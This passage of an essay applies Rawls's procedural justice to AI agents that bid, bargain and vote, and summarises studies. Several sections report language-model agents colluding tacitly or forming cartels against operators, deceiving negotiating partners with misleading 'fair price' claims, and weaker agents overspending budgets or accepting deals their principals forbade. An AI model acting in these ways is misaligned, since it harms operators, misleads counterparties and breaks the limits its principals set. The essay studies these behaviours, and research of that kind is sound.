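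If all three agents in the example made this mistake, they would bid $20, $13.33 and $6.67. The right agent would win, but at two thirds of the proper price. If only the first agent made it, its $20 bid would tie with the second agent's, and the tie-break might give the hour to the wrong agent. An operator that relies on the auction's guarantee should therefore test the exact wording it plans to use.

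### Better bids without better explanations

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and Zhu and colleagues found that better bids did not come with better explanations. Telling the four older models that their bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans written after this advice repeated it. Laying out what happens if a bidder wins or loses cut the error to $1.29, but the share of plans mentioning the second-price rule stayed at about 33%.

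When models were asked to consider the worst case, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the average error barely moved, from $3.24 to $3.07. Reading the plans was clearly no substitute for looking at the bids. The effects of the two helpful explanations narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for all twenty changes the researchers tried.

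If an agent's bid is good, a bad explanation for it doesn't affect who wins. The explanation matters more for predicting what the agent will do when the rules change. GPT-4o planned to bid below its own valuation of the item in 66% of first-price auctions, where that is sensible, and in 68% of second-price auctions, where it is a mistake, so the payment rule hardly affected its plans.

Humans are not much more accurate bidders than AI models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with published experiments on people. In one of those experiments, 67% of human bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value, 27% matched it and 6% were below. By contrast, 81% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids were too low.

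The average error, as a percentage of the average correct bid, was 5.6% for people, 8.7% for GPT-4o, 0.2% for the reasoning model GPT-5-mini and 55% for the small model Llama-3-8B. The human figure was reconstructed from published summaries, so small differences mean little. Clock auctions helped both people and GPT-4o in a related setting, but GPT-5-mini never completed one. It stated the right strategy but then failed to answer step by step, so the format that is simplest in theory may be useless for a particular agent.

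The proof also assumes that bidders know their own values. Suppose instead that the agents are bidding for a dataset that is worth the same to all of them, but each has only a rough estimate of its value. The winner is then likely to be whoever overestimated most, a problem known as the winner's curse. Even GPT-5-mini made substantial errors in auctions like this. In any case, the criterion of giving the good to whoever values it most doesn't determine a winner when everyone's value is the same.

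### Giving the hour to whoever needs it most

Suppose the lab needs the hour to finish an analysis that a patient's doctor is waiting for. The lab would pay $30, but only $12 of its grant is left. The company values the hour at $20 and has plenty of money. If the lab's agent bids all $12, the company wins and pays $12.

Nobody broke a rule or bid badly, but a bid depends on the bidder's budget as well as its needs. *Market-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as competing retailers, explicitly tells each bidder not to spend more than its funds. Even a principal that can afford any likely price may outbid one that needs the item more, simply because it cares less about the money.

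Budgets complicate the first criterion too, so defenders of auctions should say what they mean by "value." If they mean what an agent is willing and able to pay, the company valued the hour more and the auction worked. If they mean what the hour is worth to the lab, the auction failed even at the task it is supposed to do perfectly.

An auction is a fallible way to find the neediest agent. It is imperfect procedural justice in Rawls's sense only if the operator has no sure way to find that agent, such as checking a reliable record of deadlines.

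A defender of auctions could suggest giving every agent the same number of credits, usable only on this machine. This would improve on money, because wealth would no longer matter and each agent would save its credits over a week for the hours it needed most. But an agent's bids would show only how it ranks its own hours. An agent with five trivial jobs would bid as much as one with five urgent jobs.

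Another suggestion is to compensate the losers out of the price. Splitting the price equally among the three agents would spoil the auction by rewarding false bids. With values of $30, $20 and $10, the agent with the $20 value could bid $29, still lose, and raise the payment it receives from $6.67 to $9.67. The operator can avoid this by giving each agent a third of what the price would have been without that agent's bid. The agents would then receive $3.33, $3.33 and $6.67, and none could increase its own payment by changing its bid. Still, a few dollars would not give the lab the hour on the machine that it needed to finish its analysis.

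### Is there a right price?

The price is a better candidate for pure procedural justice than the choice of winner, because there is no obvious fact about what an hour on this machine should cost. If the second agent's value had been $29 instead of $20, the winner would have paid $29, and that price would have been no less fair. The winner has little reason to complain about paying $20, since it would have paid up to $30, and the operator can't point to anyone else who would have paid more than $20.

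One could instead hold that a winner should pay for what the others lose because it won. Without the first agent, the second would have had the hour, which it values at $20, and the first agent pays $20. We can state this standard without mentioning auctions, and a second-price auction always meets it if the bids are truthful. For someone who accepts the standard, the price is therefore a case of perfect procedural justice.

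The second-price rule is probably not the only one that sets a fair price, even if the argument for it is elegant. Suppose the values are $30, $25 and $10. A second-price auction sets the price at $25, while a first-price auction with equilibrium bidding sets it at $20. Vickrey proved that, under standard assumptions, the two formats raise the same amount on average. If the operator announced either format in advance and all the agents entered knowingly, neither price seems unfair. This supports the pure procedural view, provided the background conditions hold.

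One of those conditions is competition. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) studied agents that sell partly finished work to one another. When only one buyer was interested, the second-price rule set the price at zero, even though the buyer bid truthfully. With several buyers, prices rose enough for the sellers to make a profit.

A seller who has paid for electricity might object to a price of zero, which the operator can prevent by setting a minimum, called a reserve price. If fairness to the seller requires that minimum, the auction is a case of quasi-pure procedural justice, like the draw that left every agent at least three hours. However, *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a classic result by the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer that adding one bidder raises revenue by more than setting the best possible reserve price.

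The operator also has to follow the rules, and the winner of a sealed auction can't see the second-highest bid. An operator who invented a bid of $29 could charge the first agent $29 instead of $20. Bidders can guard against this by each publishing a hash of their bid before anyone reveals one, as in the commit-and-reveal coin toss. The operator could still enter a fake bidder, but would have to choose the fake bid without seeing the others and would risk winning.

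### When bidders stop competing

Suppose the three agents agree that the first will bid $30 and the others zero. The first wins and pays nothing, so the operator loses $20. The hour still goes to the agent that values it most, so the auction meets that criterion perfectly.

Such an agreement is stable in a second-price auction. To win by breaking it, the second agent would have to bid more than $30 and then pay $30 for something it values at $20. In a first-price auction, the favoured agent would bid perhaps $1, so the second could bid $2 and gain $18. But agents seem more likely to start colluding without an agreement when the auction is first-price. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated simple learning programs in repeated auctions and found that the programs settled on low bids under the first-price rule but not under the second-price rule.

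Language models can collude without an agreement too. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two model sellers set prices repeatedly. The instructions asked for long-term profit and did not mention collusion. The sellers could see each other's past prices but couldn't send messages. They soon charged more than competing sellers would, and with one set of instructions their profits came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, its prices rose further. In the revised paper, they repeat the pricing result with GPT-5.2 and find similar behaviour among model bidders in first-price auctions.

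*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied models that bid for work by choosing when to accept a payout posted by a platform. With few bidders, payouts stayed above the competitive level even though the models could not communicate. As the number of bidders grew, the models went back to competing.

When agents can talk, they may collude openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum report, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers. The instructions explained how to send messages but did not suggest a use for them, and all the models tested formed cartels. Mixing models does not reliably prevent collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to it than groups running a single model.

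Whether collusion breaks the rules depends on what the rules forbid. If the operator bans agreements about bids, agents that make one have broken the rules, and the operator can cancel the sale for that reason. If the rules allow private messages and don't mention agreements, as in many experiments, it is harder to say that the agents cheated. Agents that arrive at low bids without any messages may have followed every rule. The same difficulty arises in antitrust enforcement, which generally looks for an agreement. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* notes that coordination algorithms reach on their own falls outside such enforcement.

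Collusion without an agreement is better understood as a failure of background conditions. The price is fair only if the bidders are competing, and by the hundredth auction they are already in the habit of bidding low when bidding opens. Rawls had a similar worry that transactions can each be fair and still together create unfair background conditions for later ones.

This diagnosis is consistent with the pure view, which denies that there is an independent standard for the right price. A price is too low here if it is below what the same auction would reach if the bidders competed, so the standard refers to the procedure. A run of suspiciously low prices is evidence that the bidders are not competing, just as a run of heads is evidence that a coin is biased.

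A price of zero in a second-price auction is only evidence of collusion, because the bids alone can't show whether the agents colluded. Bids of $30, zero and zero could come from three colluding agents, or from one agent that needs the hour being auctioned and two that have no use for it. The price is zero in both cases, but the operator has a complaint about fair competition only in the first. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator would have to know how much the hour is really worth to each agent or see how their bids change when a new rival enters.

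Switching to a fixed price might not solve the problem. If there are more applicants than hours, colluding agents can all apply, even those that don't think an hour is worth the price, and pass the hours they win to the members that want them. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows that this can take goods away from outsiders who value them more. Adding bidders who have no ties to the others is more promising, though an operator with only three customers may have nobody else to invite.

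## Is an agreement fair because both agents accepted it?

If an operator auctions a computing hour and only one buyer turns up, no rival bid sets the price, so the operator and the buyer have to bargain. They can make any offers they like, and the outcome is whatever both accept.

Suppose a customer will pay $100 for an analysis that needs the lab's data and the company's software. The two agents must agree on how to split the money. If they fail, the lab can rent its data to someone else for $20, while the company gets nothing. Negotiators call this fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (2026) explains that a rational negotiator would refuse any deal worth less than their BATNA.

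The agents settle on $70 for the lab and $30 for the company. On a pure reading, this is fair if both sides agreed freely and knew what they were agreeing to. On an imperfect reading, there is a fair division, perhaps $50 each, and the agents failed to reach it. On a quasi-pure reading, some divisions are unfair, perhaps any that pays one side less than $25, and any other agreement is fair.

### Free and informed

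Acceptance alone can't make a deal fair. If the lab's agent threatened to leak the company's code, the company didn't agree freely, and if the agent lied about what the customer was paying, the company didn't know what it was agreeing to. Treating a negotiation as pure procedural justice therefore requires norms for how agents negotiate.

Brandstedt and Brülde (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Pure Procedural Climate Justice*, propose such norms for talks between countries. The countries share the goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C, but some think the richest should do the most, and others think the largest past emitters should. Both views are reasonable. The negotiators have no shared criterion for dividing the burden, so Brandstedt and Brülde argue that fairness has to come from the negotiation itself.

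Brandstedt and Brülde start from an ideal of a reasonable negotiator, who wants a good deal but also a just one. This negotiator reports facts such as emissions accurately and explains plans transparently enough for others to verify them. Under a norm of reciprocity, a bigger pledge from one country gives the others a reason to raise theirs. Under a norm of participation, everyone entitled to a say gets one, though Brandstedt and Brülde leave open who is entitled. They also propose a "reasons condition", under which negotiators consider a claim only if it rests on a reasonable moral principle and sound evidence. A country that depends on coal can ask for a longer transition, but not merely because that would suit it.

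One objection is that catastrophic warming would count as just if the countries negotiated properly and agreed to do too little. Brandstedt and Brülde reply that their theory covers only how to share the burden and takes the temperature goal as given. This answers the objection, but it makes the theory quasi-pure in Rawls's terms, because the goal excludes some outcomes no matter what the negotiators agree to.

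Brandstedt and Brülde also take no position on whether a correct division of the burden exists. Pure procedural justice, as Rawls defines it, requires that there be none. If there is one and nobody can identify it, countries could follow every norm and still agree on an unjust division. Brandstedt and Brülde allow for this, since they say the reasons to accept an outcome as just may change as people understand climate justice better. Their theory is good advice for negotiators who can't agree on what is fair, but such disagreement doesn't prove that there is no correct division.

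The norms are hard to apply to ordinary commerce. The reasons condition would exclude most haggling, since "I would like more" is not a moral principle. Full transparency would require the lab's agent to reveal that it would accept $20. A rule against deception is more realistic, but AI agents often violate even this rule.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over cheap groceries: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. In some runs, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its opponent's. A judge model scored the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The models' averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. In one example, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered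 $1.95 as a "fair price".

Despite the deception, the uninformed agents captured between 58% and 70% of the surplus, which is the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. They opened with ambitious offers, and the informed agents conceded towards those offers. The misled agents therefore had no reason to complain about their share, though they could still complain that they had not made an informed agreement. Misled agents may not continue to do this well, because training agents to earn more made them both better at bargaining and more dishonest.

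### The Nash bargaining solution

The imperfect reading needs a standard for the fair division. The best-known candidate is the solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the lab gets x dollars, that product is

(x − 20) × (100 − x − 0)

The two factors always add up to 80, so their product is largest, at 1,600, when each is 40. The lab then gets $60 and the company gets $40. A $50–$50 split scores 30 × 50 = 1,500, and the agents' actual deal of $70–$30 scores 50 × 30 = 1,500, so both fall equally short of the maximum by Nash's measure.

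Nash showed that his solution is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: no other available agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: if the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Scale invariance: measuring one side's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the solution didn't pick doesn't change what it picks.

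The last condition is the most controversial. Suppose neither side has a fallback, but the lab's grant rules cap its share at $50. Nash's solution is still $50 each, because the cap only removes options that were not the solution before. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed instead that the two sides' gains should be proportional to the most each could gain. With the cap, the lab could gain at most $50 and the company $100, so the lab would get $33.33 and the company $66.67. In the original example, with fallbacks of $20 and zero, both solutions give $60 and $40.

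*Rational Bargaining* (2026) rejects both solutions. Suppose two agents want the same indivisible hour equally and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution is to toss a coin, because giving either agent the hour outright would make the product of their gains zero. But a rational decision maker would toss a coin only when indifferent between the two results, and Nash's solution ranks the toss above either result. *Rational Bargaining* therefore sides with Harsanyi against Diamond and argues that an arbitrator can give both agents equal consideration without giving them equal expected outcomes. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also finds both solutions inconsistent with rationality.

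Anyone who judges an agreement by its distance from "the fair division" has to defend their choice of standard. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) uses a lenient one. It marks a deal as fair and efficient if the agents realise nearly all the available value and the product of their shares is at least 0.20. An even split scores 0.25, and a split of 72% to 28% still passes. Claude and GPT-5.4 reached agreement easily, but both met even this standard in only about 8% of 160 tasks.

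### Threat advantage

Nash's solution pays the lab $60 because the lab loses less if the talks fail. Rawls objects to this kind of division in *A Theory of Justice*, where he writes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

In an example by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet in adjoining rooms. They disturb each other if they play at the same time, but Matthew would still prefer that to silence, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every evening, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less, which is no reason to think he deserves them.

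Need can also weaken a bargaining position. Suppose neither the lab nor the company has a fallback, but the company is close to bankruptcy, so its first dollars matter far more to it than later ones. If y dollars are worth √y to the company, Nash's solution maximises √y × (100 − y), which gives the company only $33.33, whereas a charity dividing the same $100 would probably give it more than half.

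Rawls thinks we can learn about justice from bargaining only if it begins from a morally acceptable starting point, and he designed the original position to supply one. In later work, quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), he says that fair conditions have to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Fisher and McClennen argue that bargaining can lead to Rawls's difference principle, but only in a model that is not based on threat advantage.

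The philosopher David Gauthier defended bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He agreed that the starting point matters but excluded much less from it. His rule forbids people from improving their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been without the interaction. A party's fallback includes talent and honest alternatives, but not wealth gained by force or fraud. He also argued that agreements based on coercion are unstable. If masters free their slaves in exchange for a promise of continued service, the former slaves have no reason to keep that promise once the threat is gone.

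For Gauthier, the lab's $20 fallback counts if another customer really wants its data. If the lab could only earn the $20 by selling software it had copied from the company, its fallback would be zero, and the fair division would be $50 each. This distinction is sensible, and an operator could check which case applies. Rawls would also ask why the lab has valuable data. That is a reasonable question about a society's institutions, but a marketplace can hardly investigate it before every sale.

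A voluntary agreement also has to give each side at least as much as its fallback. If the other customer offered the lab $55 instead of $20, the lab would reject an equal split. Someone who still thought equal shares were fair would have to force the lab to accept, or admit that no voluntary agreement could be fair.

The quasi-pure reading seems the most plausible for ordinary commerce. Under it, a marketplace can prohibit threats, deception and perhaps very low payments without deciding whether the lab should get $55 or $65. But someone still has to set the limits, and banning only deals that are worse than a side's fallback excludes very little, since no sensible agent would accept them anyway.

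### Why some good deals fail

Bargaining can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit both sides. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under certain conditions, no procedure can prevent this. They assumed one seller, one buyer and one indivisible item. Each side knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only the range of the other's possible values and how likely each one is. The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Each side tries to maximise its own expected gain.

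Under these assumptions, no procedure can have all three of the following properties:

- The item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and never otherwise.
- Taking part is voluntary, so neither side expects to lose by it.
- The budget balances, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Getting both agents to report their values honestly costs money. Suppose the item is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer. A buyer that can lower the price by understating its value will do so. To remove that incentive, the operator can charge the buyer the seller's value, $40, much as a second-price auction does. By the same reasoning, the operator should pay the seller the buyer's value, $60. Both agents can then be honest and the trade takes place, but the operator has to add $20, which is the whole gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed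 that no other payment rule avoids the need for a subsidy.

Without a subsidy, the agents shade their offers. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from zero to $100. The agents submit offers simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with a value of $40 asks for about $52 and a buyer with a value of $60 offers about $48, so they miss a gain of $20. They trade only if the item is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable, so the agents lose about 16% of the total gain. When values are distributed this way, no voluntary and unsubsidised procedure achieves a larger gain on average.

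If the criterion is that every worthwhile trade should happen, bargaining of this kind is a case of imperfect procedural justice in Rawls's strict sense, because no procedure can guarantee that result. This has been proved, whereas our belief that no trial is infallible comes from long experience with courts.

The theorem's assumptions don't hold in the grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, though. The seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would suit both sides every time. It's no surprise, then, that the models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of runs.

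The theorem also assumes that agents look after their own side's interests. Two agents that told each other their true values could make every worthwhile trade and split the gain. But if one learned to misstate its value, it would profit at the other's expense.

### How AI agents bargain

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Liang and Xu compared the results with a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent makes the best offers it can and learns from the other's offers.

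The table shows the results when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| | AI agents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus, before delay costs | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus, after delay costs | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The agents almost always reached a deal and found most of the value, but they took too long. The losses from delay depend on the researchers' instructions, which cut an agent's payoff by between 10% and 60% with each extra round. A round between AI agents takes seconds, so the 66.2% figure is better understood as a stress test than as an estimate of what a real company would lose.

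A high agreement rate can include deals that agents should have rejected. The agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money, but the weakest tier of models accepted such a deal in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest tier never. An agent that accepts a loss its principal told it to refuse hasn't given the consent that the pure reading requires.

The equilibrium isn't a standard of fairness either. In equilibrium, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets about 13% of the surplus, and a patient buyer facing a very impatient seller gets about 91%, because being able to wait is a threat advantage. The AI agents shared more evenly, with the impatient buyer getting 40.2% and the patient one 70.9%. This may be a strategic mistake, but someone who agrees with Rawls about threats could welcome it.

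Other departures are harder to defend. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated car sales with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered. In 123 deals for sedans, the final price depended strongly on the first price either agent proposed and only weakly on the buyer's or seller's weight for price.

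Giving the agents better information didn't solve this. When the seller learned the buyer's priorities, the seller did worse and the buyer did better. In its reasoning, the seller usually identified what the buyer wanted, but it then gave that away without asking for enough in return.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) also found that opening offers had a strong effect. Across 100 negotiations in which each model bargained with itself, the correlation between the opening and final prices, adjusted for the range of possible deals, was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

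On the imperfect reading, this anchoring is a source of error. On the pure reading, it is unfair if the same side always opens. A fair coin also ignores the parties' preferences, but it gives both sides the same chance, whereas in many markets the seller always names the first price. The operator could make the advantage fair ex ante by drawing lots for who opens, but the agents would still miss trades between terms, such as a longer warranty for a higher price, that would leave both principals better off.

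### When one side has the better model

Differences between models can also determine who gets the money. Ríos and colleagues had six models bargain over an item that cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. In another game, where one agent proposes how to divide a stock of resources, Gemini gained an average of 83.35 units when negotiating with GPT-4.1 mini.

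In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied nine models bargaining over electronics, vehicles and houses. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and gave one side a weaker model in some deals. Buyers with a weak model paid up to about 2% more than buyers with a strong one, and sellers with a weak model received 9.5% less on average. Some weak agents also disobeyed their principals. Buyers using Qwen2.5-7B went over budget 11.8% of the time.

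These models are old, and GPT-3.5, one of the weak ones, was already outdated in 2025. But the pattern also appeared when agents bargained for real people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 to spend and let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted, and the agents then traded without human intervention. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

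The experiment also included three parallel markets for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large, since the median price was $12.

The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

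A defender of unequal models can compare using a better model to hiring a better lawyer. The person with the weaker agent still gains from the deal, or the agent should have refused it. Gauthier's rule seems to permit the advantage, since having a better model doesn't leave the other side worse off than if they had never met. Better models also create more value. When the strongest models in Liang and Xu's study bargained with copies of themselves, they achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus before delay costs, against 91.0% for the weakest tier. And an agent that gives way may not help anyone. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which reports 15,000 negotiations among five models, the most accommodating buyer got the smallest share of the surplus and completed the fewest deals.

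Brandstedt and Brülde, by contrast, treat unequal expertise as a defect in the background conditions. They ask countries to equalise the resources that affect a negotiation, such as access to climate science, before it begins, but not to equalise their wealth. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler, in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, note that all states have the same formal rights in United Nations talks, but many struggle to take part in complex technical negotiations. Likewise, a marketplace can apply the same rules to every agent and still favour people with better agents.

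The comparison with lawyers works best when people know what they are choosing. A seller who uses a cheap model for a $12 lamp, because a better one would cost more than it earned, has no complaint about losing $2. But if the marketplace assigned the seller a weaker model without saying so, the complaint is a good one, because the seller never agreed to bargain at a disadvantage. Small losses also add up if the same people have the weaker agent in every transaction. Rawls had this worry about long series of fair deals.

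Telling people which model they have is only a partial remedy, because the stronger model doesn't always win and few customers could tell from a model's name how well it will bargain. In Liang and Xu's study, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini in both roles, but Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept only 27.3% of the surplus on average when selling to flagship models from OpenAI and Google.

Giving both sides the same model doesn't guarantee an even split either. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained, the buyer got 91.4% of the surplus; with two copies of GPT-5.2, the buyer got 37.9%. An operator could look for a model that divides the surplus about evenly, such as Gemini 3 Pro, whose buyers got 53.9%. But that choice assumes that an even split is fair, and under the pure reading, there is no such independent criterion.

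Someone who holds the pure reading can still object to the model's influence on the price without knowing the right price. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, an agent sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer in two markets. The price was $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Nothing about the bike or the two people explains the difference, and the seller didn't choose the model.

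## Is a vote among AI agents a way to find the right answer or to settle a disagreement?

A vote can settle a question even when some agents still object, while a negotiated deal needs the consent of both sides. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes an AI system that runs experiments to improve a search engine. GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 vote on whether to keep or revert each change to the code, and a human scientist breaks ties.

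Whether a change improved the search results is a question of fact, and a majority can get it wrong. If a longer test would settle the question for certain, the operator should run the test. If no such test is feasible, the vote is a case of imperfect procedural justice. But suppose three agents vote on when to shut down a shared machine for maintenance, and they disagree only because their principals have different schedules. There may be no right answer, so this vote could be a case of pure procedural justice.

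Many votes involve both facts and preferences. The same three models also vote on which idea to try next, and the right choice depends on both what is likely to work and what the company wants from its search engine.

### Just laws and equal votes

Rawls treats votes on laws mainly as attempts to find the right answer. He gives majority rule a "subordinate place" because he justifies it as the best available way to get just and effective laws. He rejects the idea that whatever the majority wants is right. Even impartial, well-informed legislators who voted only on what justice requires could pass an unjust law.

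On the opposing view, a democratic result is fair because everyone has an equal say. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice itself, so they can't use it as an agreed test of their laws. Majority voting respects people on every side because it gives each person's opinion the same weight. A citizen on the losing side can think the new law unjust and still accept that the decision was fair.

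In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved a theorem that supports this view for votes between two options. He showed that majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. None of these conditions refers to a correct answer.

Rawls has the better argument when a vote threatens something a person is owed. If two agents outvote a third and delete files belonging to the third agent's principal, counting all three votes equally doesn't make up for the principal's loss. The equal-say view is more convincing for the maintenance window, provided that the principals can reasonably accept every option.

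### The jury theorem

For questions of fact, the classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and their votes are independent, then a group of three or more is more likely to be right than a single voter. Its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

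With five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

- All five are right with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360.
- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309.

These add up to 83.7%, which rises to about 98% with 25 such voters. But voting lowers accuracy if each voter is usually wrong. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time.

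Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that an objectively correct option exists. The theorem therefore gives no reason to vote on the maintenance window, where no option is objectively correct.

Even good independent voters often disagree. The five voters in the example are unanimous only 17% of the time, and a unanimous vote is right 98.6% of the time. When they split 3–2, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single voter, because two votes on each side cancel out.

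Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, studied this effect in larger panels. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers vote for each side in about 61% of votes. An operator who sees a split vote should check the margin before concluding that something has gone wrong.

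### Nine judges who make the same mistakes

The theorem's weakest assumption is that votes are independent. Rawls noticed that this fails in legislatures, where members influence one another through discussion. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that voters "notoriously" violate independence, and they prove that, under more defensible assumptions, large groups are fallible but still more likely to be right than small ones. AI models can make the same mistakes without communicating, perhaps because their developers train them on similar data.

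A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine voters count as nine if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. For any r above 0, adding voters can't raise that count above 1/r. The formula is based on how much the average of the votes varies, so it doesn't directly predict how often the majority will be right.

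Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

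Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks. The last column of the table shows the panel's estimated accuracy if each model had made its usual kinds of errors independently of the others.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| More sentence pairs | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
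| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The models agreed unanimously on 319 of the first 1,000 pairs but were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

None of the obvious remedies helped much. Rewording the instructions or changing how randomly the models answered made almost no difference. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised accuracy only to 72.2%. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

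The "correct" answers were themselves the result of a vote, and some pairs may have been ambiguous. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the problem, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Comparing the panel with the best single model is a little unfair, because Kohli needed the correct answers to know which model was best. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the first task, 4.5 percentage points below the panel, so an operator who can't tell which model is best still gains, on average, by letting them vote.

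*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with some newer models. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 0.746 for the average model. Only four of the 15 models beat the majority. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

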